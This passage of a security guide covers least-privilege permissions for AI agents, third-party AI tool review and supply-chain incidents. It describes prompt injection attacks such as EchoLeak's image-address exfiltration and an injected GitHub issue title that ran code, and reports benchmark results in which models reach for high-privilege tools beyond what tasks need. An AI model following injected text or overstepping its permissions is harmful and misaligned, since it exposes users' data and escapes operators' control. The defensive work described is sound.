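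The next step is to replace wildcards with named resources. Permissions to use other identities should come first, since removing one can cut off everything reachable through it. An AWS example limits a production role to one image repository and two named models. Where naming every resource would take months, splitting the agents between accounts helps in the meantime. With the 15 agents divided equally among three accounts, the memory wildcard would produce 75 pairs (3 × 5 × 5) instead of 225, as long as no policy allows access between the accounts.

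AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends setting a permission boundary on every agent's role. The boundary caps the role's permissions, even if someone later attaches a broader policy. Google's equivalent, the principal access boundary, limits which resources an identity can access, regardless of its other permissions.

The later change may come from the provider. Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026) tracked a policy that AWS maintains for DevOps Agent, its agent for running cloud systems. AWS released two new versions within a week, and from version 7 to version 9 it added permissions and removed none. A customer who had attached the policy would have received the additions without changing anything. A ceiling would have blocked any additions above it until someone at the company raised it.

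Organisation-wide denials suit actions that no agent should perform in any account, such as editing its own permissions or switching off logging. AWS applies these through service control policies and Google through deny policies. A mistake in one of these policies affects many accounts at once, so the company should test each policy on a small group first.

Published examples need the same testing. According to its comment, one sample deny policy in Google Cloud's guide stops agents from creating or deleting buckets, but it denies permission to create roles and delete buckets, so an agent with permission to create buckets could still create them. The guide describes its sample ceiling as a limit on agents, but the ceiling applies to every identity in the organisation. A company that copied it unchanged could lock its staff out of everything except one folder.

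Administrators should delete roles that no agent uses any more. AWS recommends reviewing access every quarter and removing what is unused. If nobody remembers what a role is for, denying all its actions for a few months is safer than deleting it immediately, because an administrator can quickly lift the denial if something breaks. After each round of changes, the reviewer should recalculate what the agent can reach, including through other identities.

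### Building a policy from usage logs

Few developers can list every permission their agent needs. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer drafts a policy from the actions a role has used, which it finds in CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services. The company running the agent then tests it under the draft policy and corrects the draft before removing the old policy.

AWS's *Deployment roles* gives a rare account of the effort needed to narrow a role's permissions, in this case a role that deploys a sample project and has administrator access by default. The developers first reviewed the code to find the permissions it needed. They then found 36 actions in CloudTrail that the review had missed, and refining the policy took seven deployments. They had to create, update, run and remove the project, since a log of normal running would not contain the actions needed to remove it. The resulting policy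 exceeded AWS's limit of 6,144 characters per policy, so they split it into three. Limits like this may tempt a team to go back to wildcards.

A log records what an identity did, which can differ from what it needs to do:

| | The agent needs the permission | The agent does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Used during the logged period | The generated policy correctly keeps it | The generated policy wrongly keeps it |
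| Not used during the logged period | The generated policy wrongly removes it | The generated policy correctly removes it |

Permissions removed by mistake are usually ones the agent needs but rarely uses. Suppose an agent needs to restore a damaged file about once every 90 days, at unpredictable times. A 30-day log would contain no restoration about 72% of the time, a 90-day log about 37% of the time, and a full-year log less than 2% of the time. A 90-day log that ends in November will also miss anything done only at year-end.

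An agent's tool calls vary from one request to the next, so a log may miss some calls the agent needs. The owner should therefore list the agent's rare tasks and run them in a test environment with logging on. For a rare task such as a restoration, temporary permission that requires a person's approval may be better than permanent permission.

Removing too many permissions at least produces an error that someone notices. But AWS warns against expanding an agent's permissions after access errors without checking whether the request was legitimate. A refused request for payroll data might come from a legitimate task the team overlooked or from a prompt injection. In the second case, a developer who grants the permission to clear the error could complete the attack.

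Excess access that an agent uses regularly produces no error. Suppose the support agent loads the whole customer table every night to find the few customers with open complaints. The log records this nightly use, so the generated policy keeps access to the whole table, even though the task needs only a few rows. If an intruder was already using the role during the logged period, the policy would also keep the permissions the intruder used.

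More logging cannot correct this, because the log does not record the agent's purpose. The owner has to compare the generated policy with the purpose in the inventory and question any access the agent does not need for that purpose. For the support agent, the developers would first change the nightly query to request only customers with open complaints, and then narrow the role to match.

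## Choosing whose permissions an agent uses for each task

An agent's role has to cover every task that users might give the agent, even after its owner has removed every unused permission. The support agent may refund an order on one request and look up a delivery date on the next. During the second request, its permission to issue refunds is useful only to an attacker. How many unneeded permissions the agent has during a task depends on whose permissions it uses.

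### Borrowed, standing and per-task permissions

An agent can use the full access of the user it is working for, have its own standing identity with fixed permissions, or receive a set of permissions computed for each task. The table compares these designs for the support agent, assuming a customer's complaint contains a prompt injection.

| Design | What the injected text could expose | Who appears in the log | Refused work and approvals |
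|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed | Everything the employee can open, including systems unrelated to support | The employee, often with no sign that an agent made the request | Few refusals, and few prompts after the first consent |
| Standing | Everything in the agent's role, possibly including records the employee can't open | The agent, often without the person who asked | Refusals when a task falls outside the role, until someone widens it |
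| Per-task | What the task needs, plus anything granted by mistake | The employee, agent and task, if the system that issues permissions records them | Refusals when the calculation omits something, and prompts for additions |

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example of borrowed access on GitHub, a code-hosting service. If a user connects a coding assistant with an older, broad type of token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two tools, both read-only. The paper cites an attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish the contents. A token that could only read the one repository would have prevented this. But the user's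 next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and that token wouldn't allow it.

A standing identity keeps an injected instruction from reaching the employee's own mailbox and payslips. But if the role covers records she can't open, the agent can become a confused deputy, giving her access to them. Standing permissions also tend to be too broad. Parkinson and his co-authors cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Surapani and colleagues argue that each consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

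A company can also combine the designs and allow a call only if the agent's role, the employee's access and the task all permit it. Suppose the agent's role lets it read and change both orders and refunds. The employee can read both but change only refunds, and the task is to find out when an order will arrive. The agent can then read orders and do nothing else.

Limiting an agent's permissions to what a task needs usually requires extra software. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools the model can use but by default do not authorise each call. For example, a framework can hide a refund tool from the model, but allowing a refund on only one order requires a check on the call's arguments.

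An agent can also keep a permission after it no longer needs it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs a second file for one step of its work. A fixed list of allowed files would leave that file available for the whole run, so the paper's system, PORTICO, grants access when the step begins and revokes it when the step ends.

### When every permission is correct

The support agent can leak data without exceeding its permissions, because it handles private orders, reads complaints from outsiders and can send email. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

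EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how the three can occur together. Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, published an account of it in June 2025. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail and files she can open. An outsider could send her an email containing text meant for the model. If she later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents, and the text could make Copilot put internal information into the address of an image.

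Her browser would then request the image automatically, sending the information out without her clicking on anything. Browser restrictions should have blocked requests to unknown sites, but Aim Labs got round them through Microsoft services that the restrictions allowed. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers were affected.

Copilot had permission to read both the email and the documents. Narrower access would have limited what could leak, but the data leaked through the display of an image, and image display would not appear on any list of the assistant's tools.

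One remedy is to prevent all three conditions from occurring in the same session. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa include this in their proposal, following a published guideline called the Agents Rule of Two. In their version, a session that has read private data counts as holding it until the session ends, because withdrawing the permission does not remove what the model has already read.

The rule, applied strictly, would stop the support agent from emailing customers, which is much of its job. The company could have an employee send each reply, or restrict the agent's mail tool to the address on the order. Restricting the address keeps data from strangers, but the customer who wrote the injected complaint would still receive the reply, so the company would also need to limit the agent to that customer's orders.

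Borrowed access also inherits every mistake in how the company shares its files. Suppose a manager saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all 5,000 employees, although only 12 need it. The others may never have opened it because they did not know it existed. An assistant that searches everything its user can open may find the spreadsheet when someone asks an innocent question about pay bands. A prompt injection aimed at any of the 5,000 employees could also reach it.

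Per-task permissions may not help here, since a question about pay seems to justify reading files about pay. The lasting fix is to correct the sharing settings, starting with folders that are open to the whole company and hold personal or financial records. An administrator can exclude those folders from the assistant's search until their owners have checked them. Answers will be worse in the meantime, and anyone with a link to a file can still open it.

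### Whether models choose the less powerful tool

Surplus permissions would matter less if models avoided using them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether models do so with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, any of which can complete it. The low-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection. A run counts as a violation if the model uses a high-privilege tool within five turns and before trying all three low-privilege ones.

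Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tool errors caused much of the problem. Of GPT-5.2's 53 violations, 48 came after at least one low-privilege tool had failed. A company that tests an agent only when all its services are working would miss most of these violations.

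Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably lower their violation rates on ToolPrivBench. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models, which sharply reduced their compliance with harmful requests. However, one model's violation rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better, but still left violation rates between 19% and 40% on three small Qwen models.

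Newer models still have this problem. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without showing them privilege levels. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises the result as substantial over-privilege.

One possible explanation is that models do not know which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026) by labelling each tool's description with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They ran all 544 tasks on eight models with only the labels, with only an instruction to prefer low privileges and retry at the same level, with both, and with neither. A fifth condition used irrelevant labels giving each tool's response time.

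The privilege labels made models try more low-privilege tools before using a high-privilege one. On Qwen3.5-397B, the violation rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the share of tasks in which that model used a high-privilege tool at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. It usually tried each low-privilege tool once and then used a high-privilege one, which the benchmark does not count as a violation. A second attempt with any of the low-privilege tools would have worked. The irrelevant labels did not reduce violations on any model, so the reduction came from the information about privilege.

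A more useful measure for a company is how often the agent finishes the task without a high-privilege tool. These are the results for the five larger models:

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
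| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest violations but scores poorly here. It usually tried each low-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the work undone. The task completion rate of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 82.0% without labels to 45.2% with them, largely because the model began calling tools that did not exist.

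Labels and a written instruction take little effort to add, so they are worth trying on a company's own tasks. The labels have to come from someone the company trusts, since the operator of a malicious MCP server could label a dangerous tool as harmless.

Unlike these tests, *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes an attacker. Its test system, GrantBox, connects agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for work such as managing cloud machines, databases and email. The researchers wrote 100 ordinary requests and 50 injected ones, each with a plausible reason attached, and ran 500 combinations on each of four models in two modes.

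Agents that chose each step after seeing the previous result carried out the injected request in 90.55% of cases, compared with 79.05% for agents that wrote a plan first. Planning helped GPT-5, whose rate fell from 90.2% to 71.2%, but not DeepSeek-v3, whose rate rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues used no outside defences and designed the attacks to be persuasive, so the figures are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed. Developers have since released newer models. Still, the results are a strong reason to enforce limits on an agent where the model cannot change them.

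### Checking each call against the task

Progent, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, places such a check between the agent and its tools. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

1. A language model reads the request and writes the first rules, which allow only a search for that email.
2. Before every tool call, ordinary code compares the tool's name and arguments with the rules. It blocks any call that no rule allows.
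3. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The rule-writing model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post a message.
4. A logic solver, a program that compares the two sets of rules exactly, finds that the new set allows more than the old one. The change therefore needs approval.
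5. Once the agent has looked up the Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
6. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the rule-writing model into proposing a rule that allows it, the solver identifies the rule as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

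Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. In both tests, the agents completed roughly as many legitimate tasks as before. Shi and colleagues had every expansion approved automatically, to represent a careless user, so most of the protection came from the rules themselves. The attacks that still worked on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions resembled the legitimate ones.

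Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not cover an attack that changes only the agent's written answer. It would probably not have stopped EchoLeak, which sent data out through an image in the answer. A rule may also leave an argument of a tool call unrestricted. In the example, the agent may post any text to the user's Slack account, which is harmless because the user is the recipient. If the support agent has a similar rule for emailing a customer, the rule checks the address but not whether the message contains someone else's order.

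*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, which moves the check to the service that receives the call. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a quarter of her Citibank balance to Citibank from her account at another bank, Chase. Chase receives the user's task and works out the expected payment from a balance that Citibank has signed so that the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citibank. A request for $101, or for a different recipient, goes to the user for confirmation. An ordinary OAuth scope for transfers would have allowed either request.

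In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. Avoiding wrong refusals entirely is unusual among these systems, but the test tasks were unambiguous and had calculable answers. A task such as "Deal with this complaint" is too vague to determine which call a server should expect. Each service also has to adopt PAuth and run a model that translates the task into an expected call, so a company cannot impose it on an outside vendor.

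### How accurately software can predict what a task needs

The quality of per-task permissions depends on how well they are calculated. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) had models write their own permission sets for 120 command-line tasks, stating which files the agent could read, change or run. Their benchmark, AuthBench, is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name that tested PAuth.

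The leading models often left out permissions that a task required while granting others it did not need, so making a model generally stricter or looser cannot fix both errors. More reasoning did not fix them either; it made each model more consistently too broad or too narrow. Splitting the work into two steps helped. The model first works through the task to list every permission it might need, then reviews the list and removes any it cannot justify. This raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and it reduced successful attacks on every model tested.

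Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studied the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. On Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, about 30% to 33% of tasks had more than one set of permissions that was sufficient and could not be reduced further. The figure for Google was 3.2%. For example, one set might allow the agent to read calendars and another to read contacts. Neither set contains the other, so somebody has to decide which data the company would rather expose.

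Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how well a small specialised model could work out which permissions an office task needs. The study used 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. Each description was labelled with which of 15 permissions the task needed, and riskier permissions carried more weight. Noyan trained the model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

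Compared with giving every task all 15 permissions, a fixed limit for each department removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding the model raised the reduction to 84.4%. Few companies would grant everything to everyone, so the departmental limit is a fairer baseline, and the model removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under it. These figures also count permissions that the task needed and the system wrongly removed.

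With the departmental limits and the model together, 23 of the 100 test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Such tasks would fail or wait for someone to grant more access. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan also tested, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed. But it gave 42% of tasks at least one permission they did not need, compared with 23% for the specialised model.

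Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be missing a permission, and average precision had to be at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten granted permissions were necessary. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

Noyan also tested rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. The rules had no added benefit while the specialised model was working. When Noyan removed the model to simulate a failure, the rules reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Almost all the blocked tasks would have used only one permission from the forbidden pair. Blocking an agent only when it tries to use the second permission should avoid most of these refusals, though Noyan has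 not tested this.

The specialised model receives the task description before the agent opens any outside text, so an injection in a document cannot later widen the agent's permissions. This protection is lost if outsiders write the description. At a support desk where each incoming complaint automatically starts a task, the customer would write the text that determines the agent's permissions. The company should use a fixed description for such tasks and pass the complaint to the agent separately.

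With error rates this high, it makes sense to start by recording what the system would refuse while still allowing it. After a few weeks, the company can compare the record with the work employees needed done, and then start enforcing the limits on the riskiest permissions.

### What approval adds and how prompts weaken it

A person who knows the task can catch a request that the rules would allow. Successful attacks on AgentDojo fell to zero when a security-conscious reviewer checked Progent's initial rules and every expansion of them. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do.

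Asking the user to approve every tool call is much less effective. Of the 100 tasks in PAuth's tests, 26 needed at least five calls, and some of those calls included intermediate values that the user had never seen. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't check so many requests and end up turning on automatic approval. In their paper on elastic privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

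That figure does not prove that users are careless. If five of 1,000 prompts were malicious, a user who refused exactly those five would have approved 99.5%. A company can learn more by adding a few harmless test prompts that an attentive user should refuse and counting how many people approve them.

Software can take over some of the approvals, but it makes mistakes. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports that Anthropic's automatic approver reduced prompts but missed 17% of 52 selected actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. If the software replaces human review, nobody sees the actions it misses before they take effect.

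Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose discouraging agents from requesting extra permissions. An agent would start with few permissions and buy temporary extra ones from a limited budget, at a price that rises with repeated requests. It would see the prices while planning. The researchers have not yet tested the idea, and the October experiment with labels suggests that showing prices would mostly delay the use of powerful tools unless something outside the model also enforced the budget.

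Until something better is available, human approval is best reserved for actions that are hard to undo or that send data outside the company. For the support agent, this could mean refunds above a set amount and emails to any address that is not on the order. The approval prompt should name the recipient and the records involved, because an employee who sees only "Allow the agent to send email?" cannot tell a normal reply from a leak. If more than one set of permissions would be enough for the task, the prompt should also list the alternatives, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* recommends.

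## Checking a third-party AI tool before connecting it

Rules on an agent's tool calls do not cover a vendor that holds its own refresh token or a package that runs on the agent's machine with the agent's role. Either can request data without going through the agent. The company has the most control over such a tool before connecting it, when the company can still ask for changes or refuse the tool.

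### What each kind of integration asks the company to trust

| Integration | What the company trusts | Who can change it after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Online AI application with an OAuth grant | The vendor's staff, code and storage of tokens | The vendor, at any time, within the scopes it holds |
| Broker that stores tokens or keys for many services | The same, for every connected service at once | The broker's operator, and anyone who obtains an administrator's key |
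| MCP server run by another company | The operator, who sees what the agent sends and controls what comes back | The operator, between one call and the next |
| Software package, including a skill or MCP server that the company installs | Everyone who can publish a new version, and the other packages it loads | The publisher, whenever the company installs a new version |
| Downloaded model | The account that uploaded it, and the file format | Whoever controls the account, until the company keeps its own copy |

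A company can keep a package or model unchanged after review by pinning the exact version and storing a copy. It cannot do this with an online application, a hosted broker or a remote MCP server, because the vendor controls the code. For these tools, the scopes the company grants are the main limit it sets itself, so they deserve most of the reviewer's time.

Brokers need particular care because one break-in exposes many services. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests to many model providers, is a broker that companies often run themselves. Microsoft (2026) observed attackers inside a LiteLLM gateway who stole its secrets, collected data from its database and installed mining software. They probably broke in through the gateway's exposed network interface.

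A model's file format matters because some formats can run code when a program loads the file. The Safetensors format avoids this by storing only the model's numbers. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, scans uploads for malicious code. However, Orca Security describes a 2025 campaign, NullifAI, whose files evaded the scanner by using an unusual form of compression.

### The review in order

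Suppose a sales team wants an AI meeting assistant that prepares a short briefing on each day's meetings. On its consent screen, the assistant requests full access to mail and files as well as the calendar. The easiest checks come first, since any of them may be enough to decide whether to connect the assistant.

1. Record the purpose and an owner. The head of sales agrees to own the inventory entry and confirms that the team wants briefings and nothing else.
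2. Compare the scopes requested with those the purpose needs. A briefing needs the times, titles and guests of meetings, which a read-only calendar scope covers. The vendor explains that it uses mail to send summaries and files to save them. But it could send the briefing from its own address, and nobody asked it to save anything.
3. Ask where the vendor keeps refresh tokens and who can decrypt them. "We encrypt all stored data" is an incomplete answer, because the vendor's software has to decrypt a token to use it. The reviewer needs to know which programs and staff can do so.
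4. Ask about the vendor's own suppliers. These include the model provider that receives the calendar text, the hosting company, and any broker that holds the tokens.
5. Confirm the publisher's identity. The reviewer starts from the vendor's website and checks that it links to the same application that appears on the consent screen.
6. Fix the version and check the signature of anything the company installs. The online service has no version to fix, but the assistant's browser extension does. Orca reports that AI browser extensions are six times as likely as others to change their permissions after installation.
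7. Run a trial with a test account and invented meetings. One invitation can include a harmless instruction, such as a request to add a particular word to the briefing. If the word appears, the assistant follows text that outsiders can write.
8. Approve, restrict or refuse. Here the reviewer restricts the assistant to reading the sales team's calendars until the contract ends. If the vendor can't offer a version without mail and file access, the reviewer refuses it.

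The restriction matters most if someone later steals the vendor's tokens. With the original scopes, the thief could read every message and file that the sales staff can open, whereas the calendar scope exposes only meeting details. Those can still be sensitive if a meeting's title mentions a takeover or a dismissal.

The question about tokens should also cover logs. LiteLLM (2026) disclosed in March that a bug in its handling of custom safety filters could write API keys in plain text to spending logs and diagnostic records. An administrator with access to those logs could have read keys the company thought were in protected storage.

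### LiteLLM: malware in the genuine package

On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the attacker put malware into the real package. A reviewer who checked the spelling and the publisher would have found nothing wrong. Orca cites this report but classes the attack as typosquatting, in which someone publishes a fake package under a name that resembles a popular one. Datadog Security Labs also rules out typosquatting.

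The attack began with one of LiteLLM's suppliers. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko explain in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (2026) that LiteLLM's build system installed the newest version of Trivy, an open-source security scanner, without verifying it. An attacker had already compromised Trivy, and the scanner exposed LiteLLM's publishing token. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, acknowledge that the company kept its release credentials as permanent secrets in a shared build environment.

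Accounts of the exposure differ. PyPI counts more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes, whereas Dholakia and Jaff say the packages were live for about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an outside analysis that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's timing is probably the most reliable because it runs the registry and gives the intervals from upload to first report and from report to quarantine. The download counts don't measure the number of victims, since automated systems may download the same package many times.

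PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took the newest version. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version of each package along with a hash, a short fingerprint of the package file's contents. The installer rejects any file that doesn't match its hash. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), users of its official container image were not affected by the March attack because the image fixed the versions of its packages.

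The hash matters as well as the version number. Until July 2026, PyPI accepted new files for old releases, so an attacker with a publishing token could have added a malicious file to a version that companies had already approved. Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed container images, a publishing account tied to one office laptop, and Trusted Publishers, a PyPI system that gives a project's release workflow short-lived credentials. But on 21 October an attacker used the new process to publish malware as version 1.107.0.

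The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's final analysis, which replaced earlier theories about how the attacker got in. In May, LiteLLM had accidentally published the master key for an experimental agent platform. Staff noticed but never revoked the key. In October the attacker used it to get into the platform and steal a GitHub token with the organisation owner's full access, and from there obtained two engineers' tokens. Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed its rules so that any two engineers could publish a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

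The signature gave no protection because LiteLLM's own system signed the malicious release. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build record named the source repository as Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm. An automated check of the exact name would have rejected the container image.

Comparing the package with its published source code would also have exposed the malware, since IT-Administrator reports that the official source for 1.107.0 contained none. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article from Mozilla.ai, which offers a rival to LiteLLM, recommends this comparison. It also says that a compromised developer account cannot publish a malicious package at Mozilla.ai because Mozilla.ai uses Trusted Publishers. However, LiteLLM used the same system in October, and stolen developer accounts were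 still enough to publish a malicious package.

### Cline: a token that nobody revoked

Cline is an AI coding agent that developers install from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0, which remained available for about eight hours. Its only functional change was an installation script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, to the user's machine. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account.

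The weakness began with an agent that Cline used to sort incoming reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands, so a prompt injection in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. The agent had no permission to publish, but it shared stored build files with the nightly release workflow, which held the publishing tokens. An attacker could alter those files to reach the tokens through the release workflow.

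The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January, but Cline did not act until Khan disclosed it publicly on 9 February. Cline then deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. Cline now tests whether a revoked credential still works.

Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads. Orca treats these as installations on about 4,000 developer machines, but a download count cannot establish that. Rizwan found no malicious code or data theft. Still, an attacker with the same token could have published something far worse, and OpenClaw can act on a user's files and accounts once it is set up.

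### postmark-mcp and reused model names

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In 2025 an unaffiliated developer published an MCP server on npm under the name postmark-mcp, based on Postmark's open-source code. The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer. Koi Security, which sells software that vets such packages, reported the change in September, about a week after the version appeared.

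The tool needed permission to send mail, so comparing the permissions it requested with those it needed would have shown no excess. A reviewer who asked Postmark whether it had published the package would have learned that it had not, even at version 1, before the developer added anything harmful.

A familiar model name can also pass to a new owner. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name, and in some cases another person could register an account name after its owner deleted the account. Programs that requested the model by name would then download whatever the new owner uploaded. In the original 2025 research on this "model namespace reuse", Unit 42 researchers registered abandoned names and uploaded models that gave them access to the machines running them. This was a demonstration, although Orca attributes the technique to attackers. Google now scans daily for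 models whose original account has disappeared.

The table applies the review's checks to all five cases. It includes a three-day wait before installing any new version, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown.

| Case | Checks that would have caught it | Checks that would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Lock file with hashes; three-day wait | Publisher identity |
| LiteLLM, October | Lock file with hashes; three-day wait; comparison with the source; exact repository name in the build record | Publisher identity; valid signature |
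| Cline | Lock file with hashes; three-day wait; blocking installation scripts | Publisher identity; inspection of the main program, which had not changed |
| postmark-mcp | Publisher identity; trial that examined the mail sent by version 1.0.16 | Comparison of scopes; trial of an earlier version; three-day wait |
| Reused model name | Fixing the exact revision of the model; keeping a copy | Recognising the account name |

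No single check covers all five. Lock files protect only companies that have already approved a clean version, so a new customer who installed LiteLLM during the attack would have locked in the malware.

### How common flaws are in MCP servers and skills

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2%. Most of these are mistakes by honest developers, and automated scanners can flag code that nobody could exploit.

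Skills appear to be worse, though the two studies looked for different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and flagged 26.1% for at least one kind of vulnerability, including risks of data leaks and excess privilege. Skills that included scripts were about twice as likely to have a vulnerability, so a reviewer with little time could start with those.

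Deliberately malicious skills are rarer but easy to find. Pirch and colleagues note that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of them in February 2026, and that marketplaces offered over a million skills by the time of their paper. These figures don't give the share of skills that are malicious, because VirusTotal did not examine every skill on offer.

Official guidance focuses on proving where data and software came from. In May 2025 the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, published *AI Data Security*, which recommends tracking the origin of data and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. A company that had recorded a model's original hash could then detect a different model published under the same name. These checks would not have been enough for LiteLLM in October, because the signature was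 genuine. PyPI's April 2026 guidance is more practical for packages because it adds lock files and waiting periods.

### A review judges one version on one day

In September 2026, a master key that LiteLLM had exposed in May still worked. Someone reviewing the vendor that month would probably not have learned of the key, even if the team had answered every question honestly, because the team had flagged it for revocation and may have thought the problem was solved. The reviewer would have found that LiteLLM had learned from an attack and now signed its releases, restricted who could publish them and used short-lived credentials. The review would also have missed the relaxed approval rule, which came a few weeks later.

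Pinning a package to one version avoids some later changes but also keeps old flaws. LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a vulnerability in the code that checks API keys. A company that stayed on the last version before the March attack, or moved to 1.83.0, the first clean release after it, would have avoided the malware but still had this vulnerability. The owner of a package therefore has to watch for security notices and approve urgent fixes without the usual wait. PyPI notes that two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, already make this exception.

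Waiting periods can work even if everyone waits, because security companies scan new releases automatically and can find malware before it has victims. StepSecurity, for example, flagged the Cline release 14 minutes after publication. Waiting does little against a quiet change such as the one in postmark-mcp, which went undetected for more than three days.

For online services, the company can set conditions that reopen the review. These should include a request for new scopes, a change of owner, a new model provider and a security incident. The expiry date in the inventory triggers a review even if the vendor doesn't announce a change. The reviewer then repeats only the checks that the change affects, which takes less time than starting again.

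### Whether one team should approve every tool

A central team can see when several departments have connected the same vendor, negotiate narrower scopes for all of them, and revoke every grant if the vendor has a breach. It is also more likely than a sales manager acting alone to ask who can decrypt a token.

One objection to these checks is that slow approval drives staff to unapproved tools. An employee who waits six weeks for a meeting assistant may paste the notes into a personal chatbot account instead. This is plausible, but the usual figures do not establish it. IBM's finding that unapproved AI was involved in 43% of security incidents does not show whether the staff involved had faced a delay, been refused or never asked.

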